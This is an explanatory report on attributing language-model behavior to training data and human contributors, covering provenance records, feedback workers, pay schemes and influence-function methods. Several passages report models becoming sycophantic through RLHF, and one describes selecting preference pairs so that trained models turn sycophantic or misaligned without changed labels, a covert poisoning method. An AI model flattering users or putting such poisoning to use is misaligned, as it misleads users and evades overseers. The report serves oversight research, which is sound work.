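# Attributing AI model behavior to human data contributors, for oversight and for pay

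## Whose data shapes a model, and what attribution would have to show

A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, uses a very large set of numbers to predict what comes next in a piece of text. Developers set those numbers by training the model on data, most of which comes from people, such as writers of web pages and books, users who chatted with earlier models, and workers paid to judge answers. A contributor is anyone whose writing, conversation, rating or other work is in a model's training data. Training data attribution means estimating how much each record in that data contributed to a given output or behavior.

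People who oversee a model want attribution estimates so they can find the data behind a bad behavior, then correct it or decide who is accountable for it. Others want the estimates as a basis for deciding how much to pay each contributor.

### The stages of training and who supplies them

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model predicts the next word in passages of collected text. After each prediction, an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's numerical parameters to make the correct word more likely. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example "Instead of turning left, she turned". The model's early predictions are close to random, but after millions of sentences it gives higher probability to words such as "right" or "around". Only the adjusted parameters remain after pretraining. The model can sometimes reproduce a memorized passage,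 but it has no index linking an answer to the pages that influenced it, which is why attribution is a research problem.

Few developers publish what their models are trained on, but the Allen Institute for AI released the training data for its Olmo 3 model family along with the models. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) count 3.87 billion documents in the pretraining mix, or 5.93 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, make up 76.1% of the tokens, academic PDFs 13.6% and code from GitHub 6.9%. Wikipedia and Wikibooks together make up 0.04%. The contributors at this stage are authors who wrote for some other purpose. Their work is not weighted equally, because software scored each web page for quality and the developers repeated the highest-scoring pages up to seven times.

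A pretrained model continues text rather than responding to it as a request. In an example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a pretrained version of Meta's Llama 3.1 was given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It named George W. Bush, then ran on into executive orders and calendar trivia. Developers therefore fine-tune the model on examples of requests paired with good responses. People wrote most of the roughly 10,000 examples used for InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. Tülu 3, an open training recipe from 2024, used about a million, most of them written by other models.

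The next stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It relies on feedback workers, who are people paid to rate, rank, correct or write model outputs, or to write the criteria for judging them. A feedback worker compares two answers from a model and records which is better, and this record is called a preference label. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to give answers scores that predict these choices, and then train the language model to produce answers that score well. According to Lambert, RLHF mainly affects style (tone, warmth and format), which people can recognize more easily than they can specify. Academic work suggests that preference labels from models do about as well as human ones, but Lambert says the leading companies still regard their human preference data as an advantage over rivals.

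The newest stage is reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The model attempts a mathematics problem or writes code, and a program checks the result. This check replaces the reward model, but someone still has to supply hard problems and correct answers. Many valuable tasks have no automatic check, so people write rubrics for grading them. Fortune (2026) reported that contractors at Mercor, a company that recruits experts for AI developers, use detailed rubrics to grade a model's financial memos and legal briefs; job listings offered $10 to $150 an hour, and the company said it had hired 30,000 contractors in 2025. Some contractors write the rubrics themselves, under heavy non-disclosure agreements, according to *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (Advisor Perspectives, 2026).

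Users contribute at several of these points, often without noticing. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure under the European Union's AI Act, covers more than 10 trillion tokens of text. The sources include crawled web pages, data commissioned from vendors and experienced professionals, and conversations from individual users of ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, subject to their privacy settings and opt-outs. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for Claude Opus 5, also covers preference data and users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback. Both documents describe categories of sources but don't name individual contributors. The AI Accountability Lab, which grades these disclosures, found in its evaluation of Claude Opus 5 that Anthropic's summaries are mostly high-level.

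Synthetic data, meaning training text that a model wrote, makes the link between a human contributor and the trained model less direct. OpenAI used GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 to generate some of the data for GPT-6 Astra. For a later training stage of Olmo 3, the developers included 5.9 billion tokens of flashcards made from Reddit, so a Reddit user's post can shape the model through text the user didn't write.

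### Three claims under one word

Suppose a model says that the moon is 3,475 kilometers across, and the owner of an astronomy site claims that the answer came from her page. She may mean that the answer matches the figure on her page, that her page was in the training data, or that the model would have answered differently without her page. All three claims are called attribution, but they aren't always true together. If thousands of other sites give the same figure, the first two can both be true while the third is false, because the model would have learned the figure from the other sites.

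Resemblance is the easiest to establish, since it takes only a search for similar text. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, call a source that supports an output a corroborative attribution, and point out that it need not have been in the training data. A citation under a chatbot's answer is one example. It helps a reader check the answer but does little to explain why the model gave it. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a system that retrieves the training documents that the model itself represents as most similar to its output, with the caveat that this similarity is not evidence of influence.

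A developer with good files could check whether a record was in the training set. Outsiders have to infer it. They might prompt the model with half of a private text and see whether it completes the rest. *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (2026) addresses a weakness of this kind of inference. A model trained on a near-duplicate of a text often responds as if it had been trained on the text itself. A novelist who gets a positive result for her book may be detecting a review that quoted it.

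The causal claim, which Worledge and colleagues call contributive attribution, is harder to establish. Its standard measure is the leave-one-out effect, the change in a model's behavior when developers remove one record, or one person's records, and train the model again. If a model endorses a user's false belief in 60 of 100 test conversations, and a model retrained without one worker's labels does so in 57, that worker's leave-one-out effect is three conversations in a hundred. Retraining a large model for every contributor is infeasible, so researchers estimate the effect, chiefly with formulas called influence functions. The records with the largest estimated effects may have no visible connection to the output. Worledge and colleagues treat this as a practical drawback, because someone looking for the source of a false statement wants to know which of the influential records contain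 it.

*Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) says that a causal claim about training data must specify the behavior to explain, the change to the data, and how the altered model is supposed to have been trained. Rankings of influential records vary with these choices. Two methods can therefore disagree because one is inaccurate or because they estimate different effects, and it is impossible to tell which from the numbers alone.

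### The overseer and the payer

Two tasks illustrate the difference between the claims. In the first, an overseer wants to know why a model is sycophantic, meaning that it endorses a belief the user has stated or implied even when the belief is false. The overseer has good reason to look for the cause in human judgments. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows mathematically how a bias toward agreeable answers can pass from the people who label preferences into the reward model, and how training against that reward then makes agreement more frequent. In the paper's experiments, this bias in the reward was common, and the model's behavior drifted in every configuration tested.

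This overseer needs to know whether the model would flatter less if these preference labels were absent or corrected. Searching the training data for text that resembles flattery would help little. It would turn up fan mail and sales copy, whereas a preference label records only a worker's choice between two answers that a model wrote. Showing that the labels were in the training data wouldn't help either, because the overseer already knows that. A rough answer to the causal question could still be useful. If the scores point to one batch of labels, or to one sentence in the instructions that workers received, the developer can change it, retrain and see whether the flattery declines.

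In the second task, a payer has a fixed sum to divide among contributors. How much the payer has to know depends on the form of payment. A wage pays a person for time or tasks at a rate agreed before anyone knows how the work will affect the model. A fixed license fee buys permission to use a body of data for a set amount, regardless of what the model earns. A royalty varies with a contributor's measured share of a model's use or revenue. A data dividend uses profits from data-dependent technology to fund a payment or public benefit owed to people for data they have already contributed.

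A wage requires none of the three claims, only a record of the work. A fixed fee requires at most the claim of membership. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2025) describes a deal under which OpenAI pays News Corp more than $250 million over five years. Google pays Reddit $60 million a year. The publisher HarperCollins licensed books at $5,000 each and split the money evenly with the authors, so an author needed to show only that her book was on the list of licensed works. Only seven of the 24 major deals that Oderinwale and Kazlauskas examined paid the people who created the data. That shortfall has little to do with measurement. Journalists at Le Monde receive 25% of the newspaper's revenue from such licensing, though nobody computed their influence on a model, because their union had the leverage to get it.

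A royalty requires a causal claim if it is supposed to reflect what each contributor did for the model. The payer then has a harder job than the overseer, who can work with one behavior and a short list of possible sources. The payer must score every contributor on a common scale that covers all the model's paid uses. Contributors would also have a motive to inflate their scores. A data dividend avoids most of these problems because it rests on the broader claim that the technology depended on people's data collectively. The payer could also divide the sum equally among everyone on a membership list. This would cost little to administer, but a person who wrote one comment would receive as much as a person who wrote a textbook.

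### Who is asking, and why

Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues (2026) give the most developed account of how to match a kind of attribution to a purpose, in *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models*. They sort the technical options much as above, into similarity to existing content, causal influence on the model, and any use of the data in development or deployment, and argue that no single option can serve everybody. A novelist may accept training on her books if the developer pays her, while an academic may let a chatbot draw on his papers for free but want citations in return. A blanket license can satisfy some people who want money without anyone tracing particular answers to their work, but someone building a reputation gains nothing from a deal that doesn't name her.

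One proposal is for the parties to negotiate case by case. They first identify who has a stake and what the model is for. Then they bargain over what attribution should achieve. Even a goal as modest as fact-checking can be contentious, because users want simple answers for free, creators want exact quotation and a share of the revenue, and the company wants to keep its revenue and its users. The parties choose the technical details last, such as whether to attribute facts, characters or style, which criterion to use, and in what order to display the sources.

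A recent agreement in Denmark roughly follows this pattern. An organization representing 99% of the Danish news industry made a deal with ProRata, whose search service looks up articles and writes its answers from them. ProRata advertises a 50% share of revenue for its content partners. Because the service fetches articles when it answers, it can log which ones it used without having to determine what the model learned in training. Such a log can't show how pretraining text or preference labels influenced an answer.

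Wührl and colleagues also describe a harder case, a writing assistant whose developer pays authors in two ways. Every author in the training data receives a share of a license fee, which requires proof of use. Authors can also earn money when the assistant suggests something close to a rare plot or character from their books. The user sees the source, and the author receives a very small payment, then a somewhat larger one if the user adopts the idea. This second method depends on resemblance, so it would reward an author even if their book had no effect on the suggestion. The parties might reasonably accept that, since a writer worried about plagiarism cares about the resemblance, whatever its cause. Paying for resemblance also gives people a reason to republish old material for the credit, so Wührl and colleagues would favor the oldest of several matching sources.

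They acknowledge that better measurement alone would not give creators much bargaining power, because a company that can take data without a license has little reason to negotiate over its value. They do not address a further difficulty, which is that feedback workers have no clear place in their framework. Its five groups of participants are creators, publishers, platforms, the AI industry, and readers or users, though it leaves room to add others. Creators are people who meet the standards of authorship in their field. A worker who marks one answer as better than another is hardly an author in that sense and fits none of the other groups. The overseer with the flattering model would want to start with those workers' records.

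## Linking each training record to a person

Suppose the overseer of the flattering model had perfect influence scores. The highest-scoring record might be number 48,113 in a preference file, which consists of a prompt, two answers and a mark beside the second answer. She still wouldn't know who made the mark, what instructions that person was following, or whether a colleague had chosen the other answer. An influence calculation uses the rows of a dataset, so it can't recover facts that nobody stored there. Those facts belong in a provenance record, which links a training record to its source, its maker and the terms on which the developer obtained it.

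### What a provenance record has to hold

In *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators*, Jia, Oala and colleagues (2026) call for records that list every source of a dataset, including small contributors, and describe how the developer used the data. They leave open exactly what these records should contain. The contents would have to vary with the type of training record, roughly as follows.

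| | Document | User conversation | Preference label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker | Author, and the site that supplied the copy | Account identifier, and which passages the user wrote | Worker identifier, and the vendor that hired the worker |
| Time and terms | Date of collection and license on that date | Date and privacy setting on that date | Date, contract terms and pay |
| Influences on the content | Earlier versions, and any model that rewrote it | Version of the model that replied | Instructions in force, tools used, reviewers who changed the label |
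| Treatment afterwards | Duplicates deleted, filters applied, number of repeats | Passages removed or rewritten | Other workers' votes on the same item, and the rule for combining them |

The preference label needs the fullest record because it contains the least information about who made it. A web page may have a byline, and a conversation at least contains the user's words, but a preference label contains nothing the worker wrote. Conversations are also hard to attribute, because the model wrote half of the text and the user may have pasted in an email or essay by a third person.

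Academic papers give some idea of which of these facts people record. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to extract the details of 2,667 human labeling tasks from 1,603 papers on language technology published between 2018 and 2025. Researchers frequently reported how they recruited workers, what expertise those workers had and how much those workers labeled. They often left out the workers' training, language proficiency and pay, and how disagreements were settled. Reporting improved over the period but remains uneven. Commercial developers may keep better records than academics publish, but outsiders cannot check.

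### Where the link breaks

The difficulty of linking a document to a person starts with collection. The OECD's *From scraping to ethical sharing* (2026) describes how large-scale scraping supplied widely used datasets such as Common Crawl, frequently without explicit consent or compensation. A scraper stores a page and its address, which identifies the host, but the author may be an anonymous commenter on the site or someone the page quotes. Later copying loses more information. Jia and colleagues cite an audit of over 1,800 datasets in which more than 70% lacked license information, and error rates were above 50% among those that stated a license.

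Deduplication, the removal of repeated text before training, can lead to the wrong person being credited for a record. If forty sites carry the same poem, the developer may keep one copy and delete the rest. The poem's influence on the model then appears to come from the site that hosted the remaining copy, even if the developer deleted the copy from the poet's own page. Keeping a list of the deleted copies' addresses would help, though it wouldn't establish which site had the poem first.

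Preference labels usually pass through a vendor. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers set their models' values, reports that Anthropic leaves the hiring and management of labeling workers to outside platforms. The platform can then know a worker's name while the developer sees only a number. The link between number and name is lost if the platform closes or reissues its numbers, and one person who works for two platforms looks like two people. Voting removes more information. When five workers judge the same pair of answers, a developer may store only the majority's choice. The training data then has no record of the two who disagreed, and crediting the other three would require the individual votes.

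A developer who wanted to keep complete records would also face technical obstacles. Jia and colleagues point out that a single dataset may combine the work of millions of people, so the records need a compact way to represent combinations of sources. Filters and training settings also affect what each source contributes, and companies may not want to disclose them. Jia and colleagues suggest building automatic logging into software that developers already use, such as PyTorch, but they are less hopeful about incentives. Most of the 73 public data deals they examined don't mention sharing revenue with contributors, and someone who sold their data for a lump sum has no financial reason to help maintain records of where it goes.

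### Whose judgment a label expresses

Even with a complete record, the overseer has to decide what it means that a particular worker made the mark. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three conceptual models of the feedback worker's job: extension, evidence and authority.

In the extension model, workers apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to decide. OpenAI described its work on InstructGPT this way. Its researchers wrote the instructions, answered questions about hard cases in a shared chat room, and used 75% agreement with their own choices as a soft cutoff when selecting workers. A designer who thinks a label is wrong can overrule it. Disagreement among workers counts as noise, so a majority vote loses little important information.

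On the evidence model, the worker supplies independent information, which may concern a fact, such as a correct drug dose, or what a community finds offensive. Coyne places Anthropic's early RLHF work, which mostly let workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves, under this model. The right way to combine votes depends on the question. For the drug dose, a majority of competent judges is more likely to be right than any one of them. For offensiveness, the developer should keep the percentages, because it wants to know the spread of opinion.

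Under the authority model, workers help decide how the system should behave because of whom they represent. Coyne compares them to a "mini-legislature", which could settle whether a chatbot should take sides on a contested political question. No single worker has this authority. The panel has to be random or representative, and the developer has to accept its decisions. Few existing workforces would qualify. According to *Decoding Alignment*, more than 70% of the workers in Anthropic's early project had an undergraduate or master's degree, so they were much more educated than the American public.

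Coyne argues that the extension model leaves responsibility with the developer, while the other two models disperse some of it. He warns that a developer could advertise its workers as independent experts or representatives while keeping control through instructions and screening, and so appear less responsible for harm than it is. Credit should follow a similar pattern. A worker who extends someone else's judgment deserves pay for skill and care, but credit for the judgment itself belongs largely to whoever wrote the instructions. A worker who acts as an expert witness has a better claim to credit for being right, and deserves some blame for being careless. On the authority model, the credit belongs to the panel, and a dissenting vote is not an error.

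Real projects often mix the models implicitly. Coyne notes that in some of its instructions, OpenAI asked workers to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" without specifying by whose standard. Some workers would then guess at company policy while others consulted their own consciences, and the file would not show which standard each worker had used. He leaves open whether this confusion contributes to sycophancy.

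### The author of the instructions

Fieldwork on data labeling suggests that the extension model describes much of the work, whatever the developer intends. Miceli and colleagues (2020), in *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, observed image-labeling companies in Buenos Aires and Sofia and conducted 24 interviews. Doubtful cases went from workers to a reviewer, then to a team leader, then to quality control, and finally to the client. One reviewer in Buenos Aires recalled being certain of her interpretation until the client rejected it and she concluded that she had been wrong. In another project, the client let the team invent its own categories for vehicles at a gas station, and the team tried to guess what the client would want.

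Miceli and Posada (2022), in *The Data-Production Dispositif*, found similar deference in 210 instruction documents and 55 interviews, mostly with workers in Venezuela and Argentina. A worker named Gonzalo described a task on hateful speech in which "kick the latinos out" did not count as hateful. As a Latin American, he disagreed, but the client would mark his work wrong if he said so. A provenance record linking him to that label would be accurate, but the label would be the opposite of his opinion.

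Both studies concern older labeling work, mainly on images and social media posts, and judging a chatbot's answers probably depends more on personal taste. Kunilovskaya and colleagues cite research in which people's demographic background affected what they labeled offensive, and their political attitudes affected what they labeled sexist. A label therefore partly reflects the worker who made it, and how much depends on the task and how strictly the work is reviewed.

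Suppose 200 workers follow an instruction to prefer supportive answers. If the developer removes one worker's labels and retrains the model, flattery may hardly change, because the other 199 applied the same rule. Flattery may fall sharply if the developer removes every label made under that instruction. In that case, the person who wrote the instruction had the largest effect, but the preference file doesn't name them. Miceli and colleagues found that the companies they studied recorded neither the people behind labeling decisions nor the criteria they used. A dated copy of each set of instructions, with its author's name, would take little effort to keep and would let the overseer test the effect of an instruction directly.

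### Workers who use AI

A worker can also have a chatbot make the judgment. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected written responses from online workers. Of those 100, 44 had noticed responses written by AI. The true frequency is hard to know because researchers can count only what they notice. Of two earlier studies the paper cites, one estimated that 30% to 40% of workers used language models to produce text, and the other found that 34% of participants admitted using them for open-ended questions.

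Of the 44 researchers, 28 pointed to AI-like writing and 28 to suspiciously fast completion. Only five used detection software, which is unreliable. All this evidence comes from tasks where people write prose. A preference label has no style, so a worker who pastes both answers into a chatbot and clicks the one it recommends leaves almost no evidence except timing.

That makes the worker's own report the best source for the "tools used" entry, but workers have reason to leave it blank. In the survey, 38.6% of the researchers who had noticed AI use rejected submissions, and the same share blocked workers. Workers are more likely to answer honestly if they aren't penalized for it, for instance if the client permits some tools and asks only which ones they used. But a payer who wants to reward human judgment would have to pay different rates for work done with and without AI, which would again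 give workers a reason to hide their tool use.

### Traits from an upstream model

Developers also deliberately use models as sources of text and feedback. In constitutional AI, for example, designers write principles and a model judges which answers comply. Coyne describes the result as a mixture of the designers' preferences, which the principles extend, and the meaning the model gives a word like "harmful", which comes from the huge body of text it trained on. Credit for one of these judgments would be split between a few known designers and millions of unknown authors.

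Research on subliminal learning shows that an upstream model can also pass on traits that are invisible in the data. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) repeats the original experiment by Cloud and colleagues. The researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves, say, pandas, and have it continue lists of numbers. They remove everything except numbers and train a "student" copy of the same base model on the lists. The student then names pandas as its favorite animal more often than a student trained on an ordinary model's numbers does. A classifier trained to distinguish the two kinds of list did barely better than chance, so an inspector reading the records would find nothing wrong. The effect was strong in Alibaba's Qwen model, weaker in Google's Gemma and almost absent in Mistral's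 Ministral.

*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) found the effect in ordinary sentences. A dolphin-loving model paraphrased statements hostile to dolphins, and strict filters discarded unfaithful versions. Student models trained on the paraphrases chose dolphins 18 percentage points more often than those trained on a neutral model's paraphrases. An AI wrote the original statements, but if a person had written them, a record naming only that person would have credited the students' preference for dolphins to someone who wrote against them. For the same reason, a full record of the flashcards that Olmo 3's developers made from Reddit posts would include the post, the model that rewrote it, and the prompt that model received.

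Preference labels can carry such traits too, at least when a model does the judging. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026), a judge model prompted to love cats chose among number lists written by a neutral student model. To isolate the bias, the judge's choices were the lists whose likelihood rose most under that prompt. Training the student on these choices raised its preference for cats, and training it on the reversed choices lowered it. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) ran a more realistic test, in which the student learned from a judge's complete scores, and detected transfer in 17 of 48 settings. The effects were small, the students had fewer than two billion parameters, and judges from a different model family had no detectable effect.

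Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) seriously challenge this whole line of research in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They found that the effect depends on LoRA, a method that saves compute by training a small add-on to a model instead of all its parameters. The effect vanished when they trained every parameter, and it usually weakened or vanished when the test prompt differed from the training prompt. They tested only open models learning from number lists, so their results don't settle what happens with other data or in commercial training. The evidence supports keeping a record of every upstream model, but not assuming that each one passes on its personality.

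*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a case closer to the overseer's problem. The researchers started with 740,000 existing preference pairs and used a small model to select 25,000 in which a particular prompt most increased that model's preference for the winning answer. By varying the prompt, they could choose subsets that made other models sycophantic or misaligned, without changing any labels. An influence score might correctly flag the selected labels, and a reader of the provenance file might then blame the workers who made them, although each had judged an ordinary pair in good faith. The choice of filter was responsible, so the record has to include it too.

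### What an outsider can compute

Most contributors have neither the model nor the files. In *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested how well an outsider could estimate influence by training a substitute model on the same data. They compared the substitute's predictions with how the real model behaved after retraining on random subsets of the data, and scored them on a scale where 1 means a perfect relationship and 0 means none. For a small image classifier, a substitute with the same design scored 0.32, a version a quarter of the size scored 0.28, and a well-known but different design scored 0.10. For the language model GPT-2, a substitute two-thirds of its size did about as well as a full copy, but both scored only about 0.17.

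Knowing the model's general design therefore helps attribution a good deal, but being able to ask the model questions does not. Attribution hardly improved when Zhang and colleagues trained some substitutes to imitate the real model's answers. This is a problem for anyone who can access a commercial model only through a chat window.

Every one of these tests also gave the outsider the full training data. Zhang and colleagues defend this assumption partly by pointing to disclosure laws such as the EU's AI Act, but the summaries that developers have published under that law describe only categories of sources. A novelist has her own book but not the other training records, and she would need those to measure her book's influence. She can look for passages that resemble hers, or test whether the model seems to have trained on her text. She can also compute her influence on an open model such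 as Olmo 3, but the result applies only to that model. A feedback worker may not have a copy of their own labels. Some contributors have a legal right to see data about themselves, but their own records would not be enough for the calculation. For a closed model, the developer or an auditor with inside access has to run the calculation, and the contributor has to trust the result.

### The cost to privacy

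Better records would make all of this easier, but they would also expose the people in them. A record that links times, votes and tools to a worker's identifier also documents that worker's speed and obedience. Miceli and Posada found instructions that threatened workers with bans or loss of pay, and tools that measured their performance. They also describe a project in Argentina in which workers photographed their own identity documents and those of relatives to train a forgery detector. The workers signed consent forms, which a provenance record would list as "consent given", even though a non-disclosure agreement prevented their manager from fully explaining what the client planned.

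Replacing a user's name with a number offers limited protection, because a user who mentions her illness, employer and street has identified herself in the text. On a small team, someone with the shift schedule can match a timestamp to a worker. The demographic details that would show whether a panel is representative add to the risk, but a developer could publish them for the panel as a whole and keep them out of individual records.

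The overseer needs much less personal information than the payer. To find out whether an instruction, a filter or an upstream model made the chatbot flatter people, she needs the entries for these and a way to group the labels, but rarely anyone's name. Developers could keep that information for every label with little loss of privacy. The vendor or an independent trustee could hold the key that matches numbers to names, and release it only for a stated purpose such as payment or a serious investigation. A payer who owes royalties needs that key for as long as the model earns money, and must also keep contributors' addresses and bank details up to date. Paying for conversations would mean keeping a link between a person and what they once typed to a chatbot, possibly for years, for a payment that might be very small.

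## Computing how much a training record influenced an output

Even if a developer has kept good provenance records and lets the overseer run calculations on the model itself, measuring every record's leave-one-out effect directly would be infeasible. For Olmo 3, it would take 3.87 billion extra training runs, one for each pretraining document. Statisticians faced a smaller version of this problem in the 1970s and 1980s, when they wanted to know which data points a regression depended on most. They derived formulas that estimate this from a single fit, and Koh and Liang adapted them for modern machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017).

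### The influence function, step by step

To estimate the effect of removing a record, we calculate how fast the model's parameters change when we reduce the record's weight very slightly, then assume they keep changing at that rate until the weight reaches zero. This version of the derivation follows Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), *Under the Influence*.

Training looks for parameters θ that minimize the average loss over n records. The loss ℓ(z, θ) measures how badly a model with parameters θ predicts the record z. Call the best parameters θ*, and give one record z a small extra weight ε:

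θ(ε) minimizes (1/n) Σ ℓ(zᵢ, θ) + ε ℓ(z, θ)

With ε = 0 this is ordinary training. Every record starts with a weight of 1/n, so ε = −1/n removes z entirely.

At a minimum, the loss has zero slope in every direction. The gradient ∇ℓ lists these slopes, one for each parameter, so for every value of ε:

(1/n) Σ ∇ℓ(zᵢ, θ(ε)) + ε ∇ℓ(z, θ(ε)) = 0

Now differentiate with respect to ε, at ε = 0. The parameters move, which changes all the gradients in the sum, and the record z gains weight, which adds its own gradient:

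H · dθ/dε + ∇ℓ(z, θ*) = 0

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. It describes curvature, or how quickly the slopes change as the parameters move. Solving for the movement gives:

dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ*)

Giving a record more weight in training shifts the model's parameters toward values that predict that record better. They shift furthest in directions of low curvature, where moving them only slightly increases the loss on the other records.

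A list of billions of parameter changes is of no use to an overseer, so the last step converts it into a change in behavior. Let f(θ) be a number that measures the behavior, such as the loss on a particular answer. By the chain rule, f changes at the rate ∇f(θ*)ᵀ dθ/dε, and multiplying by −1/n gives the estimate for removal:

change in f from removing z ≈ (1/n) ∇f(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ*)

If f is the loss on an answer, a positive result means the answer would be less likely without the record. Many papers leave out the 1/n, which doesn't change the ranking of records but is needed to calculate the size of the effect.

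Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) point out in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* that this takes much less computation than retraining because the product ∇fᵀH⁻¹ is the same for every record. A developer can compute it once for each behavior. Scoring a record then takes only its gradient and a dot product, which means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the results.

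### A mean of four numbers

An example with one parameter is small enough to check by hand. The data are 1, 2, 3 and 10, and the model is a single estimate θ. The loss on a record x is half the squared distance, ½(θ − x)², so training sets θ to the mean, 4. The gradient for x is θ − x. The second derivative is 1 for every record, so the Hessian is 1. The behavior of interest is the estimate itself, so ∇f is 1.

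The gradient for the record 10 is 4 − 10 = −6. The formula gives ¼ × (−6) = −1.5, so it predicts that the estimate would fall to 2.5. Retraining without that record gives the mean of 1, 2 and 3, which is 2, so the true change is −2.

The formula underestimates the change because it treats the curvature as constant when the record is removed. In this example the exact solution is θ(ε) = 4 + 6ε/(1 + ε). The influence function keeps the 6ε but omits the denominator, which is the Hessian after reweighting. Removing one of the four records reduces the curvature by a quarter, so the denominator falls to ¾ and the exact change is −1.5 divided by ¾, or −2. Statisticians make this correction by dividing by 1 − h, where h is the record's leverage, a measure of how much it determines its own fit. Here h is ¼. *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (Liu, Serrà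 and colleagues, 2026) derives the same factor for image generators but leaves it out because including it barely improved the rankings.

One record among billions usually has so little leverage that the gap hardly matters, but it may matter for a large contributor, because the formula adds up the effects of individual records. For removing both 3 and 10, it gives 0.25 − 1.5 = −1.25. The true change is −2.5, since the mean of 1 and 2 is 1.5. A contributor who supplied both records, half of this dataset, would appear to have had half of their real effect.

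### Why large models need approximations

The derivation assumes that training reached a true minimum and that the Hessian has an inverse. Neural networks generally satisfy neither condition. Developers stop training early, and many different parameter settings fit the data about equally well, so the Hessian may have no inverse or may curve downward in some directions. Grosse and colleagues replace it with a matrix that never curves downward and add a small constant, called damping, to guarantee an inverse. The formula then approximates the effect of training the finished model a little more on the record, with a penalty for moving its parameters or its other predictions far from their current values. This effect is similar but not identical to the leave-one-out effect.

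The other obstacle is size. The Hessian of a model with 8 billion parameters has 64 billion billion entries. Older methods avoid writing out the matrix by approximating the answer step by step, but they can need thousands of steps, each taking at least as much compute as a gradient. Even if the Hessian were no longer a problem, the developer would have to compute a gradient for every training record and either store it or compute it again for the next question. Most methods in use are different compromises between these two problems.

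### Comparing gradients

The compromise that needs the least computation is to ignore curvature, as the 2020 method TracIn does. When the training algorithm processes a record, it moves the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces the loss on that record. If this step also reduces the loss on the answer under investigation, the record helped produce that answer. The reduction is roughly the step size times the dot product of the loss gradients for the record and the answer. TracIn sums these products over several checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training.

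A simpler version uses only the finished model, which amounts to replacing the Hessian in the influence formula with the identity matrix. Sindlinger and colleagues describe this version as needing by far the least computation of the three they compared, since it requires one gradient per record and no preparatory pass over the data. The argument for using the extra checkpoints is that a record may have most of its effect early in training. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) similarly criticizes standard influence functions for using only the final model and missing how each record affected the updates during training.

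Full gradients are hard to store because each has as many entries as the model has parameters. Researchers usually compress them with random projections, which turn a very long list into a much shorter one while roughly preserving dot products. LoGra reduces the computation this compression requires. The gradient for one layer is a grid of numbers, and LoGra shrinks it with two small random matrices, one for the rows and one for the columns, instead of one enormous matrix. A newer method, LoRIF, stores each shrunken grid as a single row and a single column. According to *Follow the Gradient* (2026), which builds on LoRIF, this takes 64 numbers per layer instead of 1,024, and LoRIF has extended gradient-based attribution to models with 70 billion parameters.

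TrackStar, introduced in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024), adds several corrections to this basic method. It first divides each entry of a gradient by its typical size, which the training algorithm has already recorded, and compresses the result to 65,536 numbers. It then applies a rough approximation of the Hessian, a matrix based on how the compressed gradients vary together. Part of this matrix comes from the test questions. If thousands of questions end in "is located in the following country", their gradients share a large component that reflects only the wording, and the correction reduces the weight of that component. Finally, TrackStar scales every gradient to the same magnitude, because otherwise long, irrelevant passages with large gradients tend to rank highest.

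Most of TrackStar's computation goes into a single pass over the training data to build an index, which can then be used for any number of questions. For a model with 8 billion parameters and 365 million training passages, the index took up 87 terabytes, or roughly 240 kilobytes per passage, about a hundred times the size of the text. With this index, TrackStar can search a whole pretraining corpus without first narrowing it down by some other method. This suits a developer who expects many questions about one model better than someone with a single question, who would have to build the whole index for one search.

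### Approximating the curvature

K-FAC uses a more detailed approximation of the Hessian. It assumes that the network's layers don't interact, so each layer has its own, smaller matrix. A layer's gradient is the product of its inputs and the error signal that training sends back to it. K-FAC treats these as statistically independent, which lets it replace the layer's matrix with two much smaller ones. For example, a layer with 4,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has 16 million parameters, so its part of the Hessian has 256 trillion entries. K-FAC needs only two matrices of 16 million entries each, which are easy to invert.

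EK-FAC refines K-FAC by measuring the curvature again along K-FAC's main directions, which requires another pass over the data. Sindlinger and colleagues found that the two methods gave nearly identical rankings and used plain K-FAC for their main experiments.

Grosse and colleagues applied EK-FAC to models with up to 52 billion parameters. They computed each training gradient once, compared it with dozens of queries (the outputs to be explained) at once, and then discarded it. This saves disk space, but each new batch of queries requires computing the training gradients again. Compute limits allowed them to search only a fraction of the pretraining text, and they included only some of the model's layers in the calculation.

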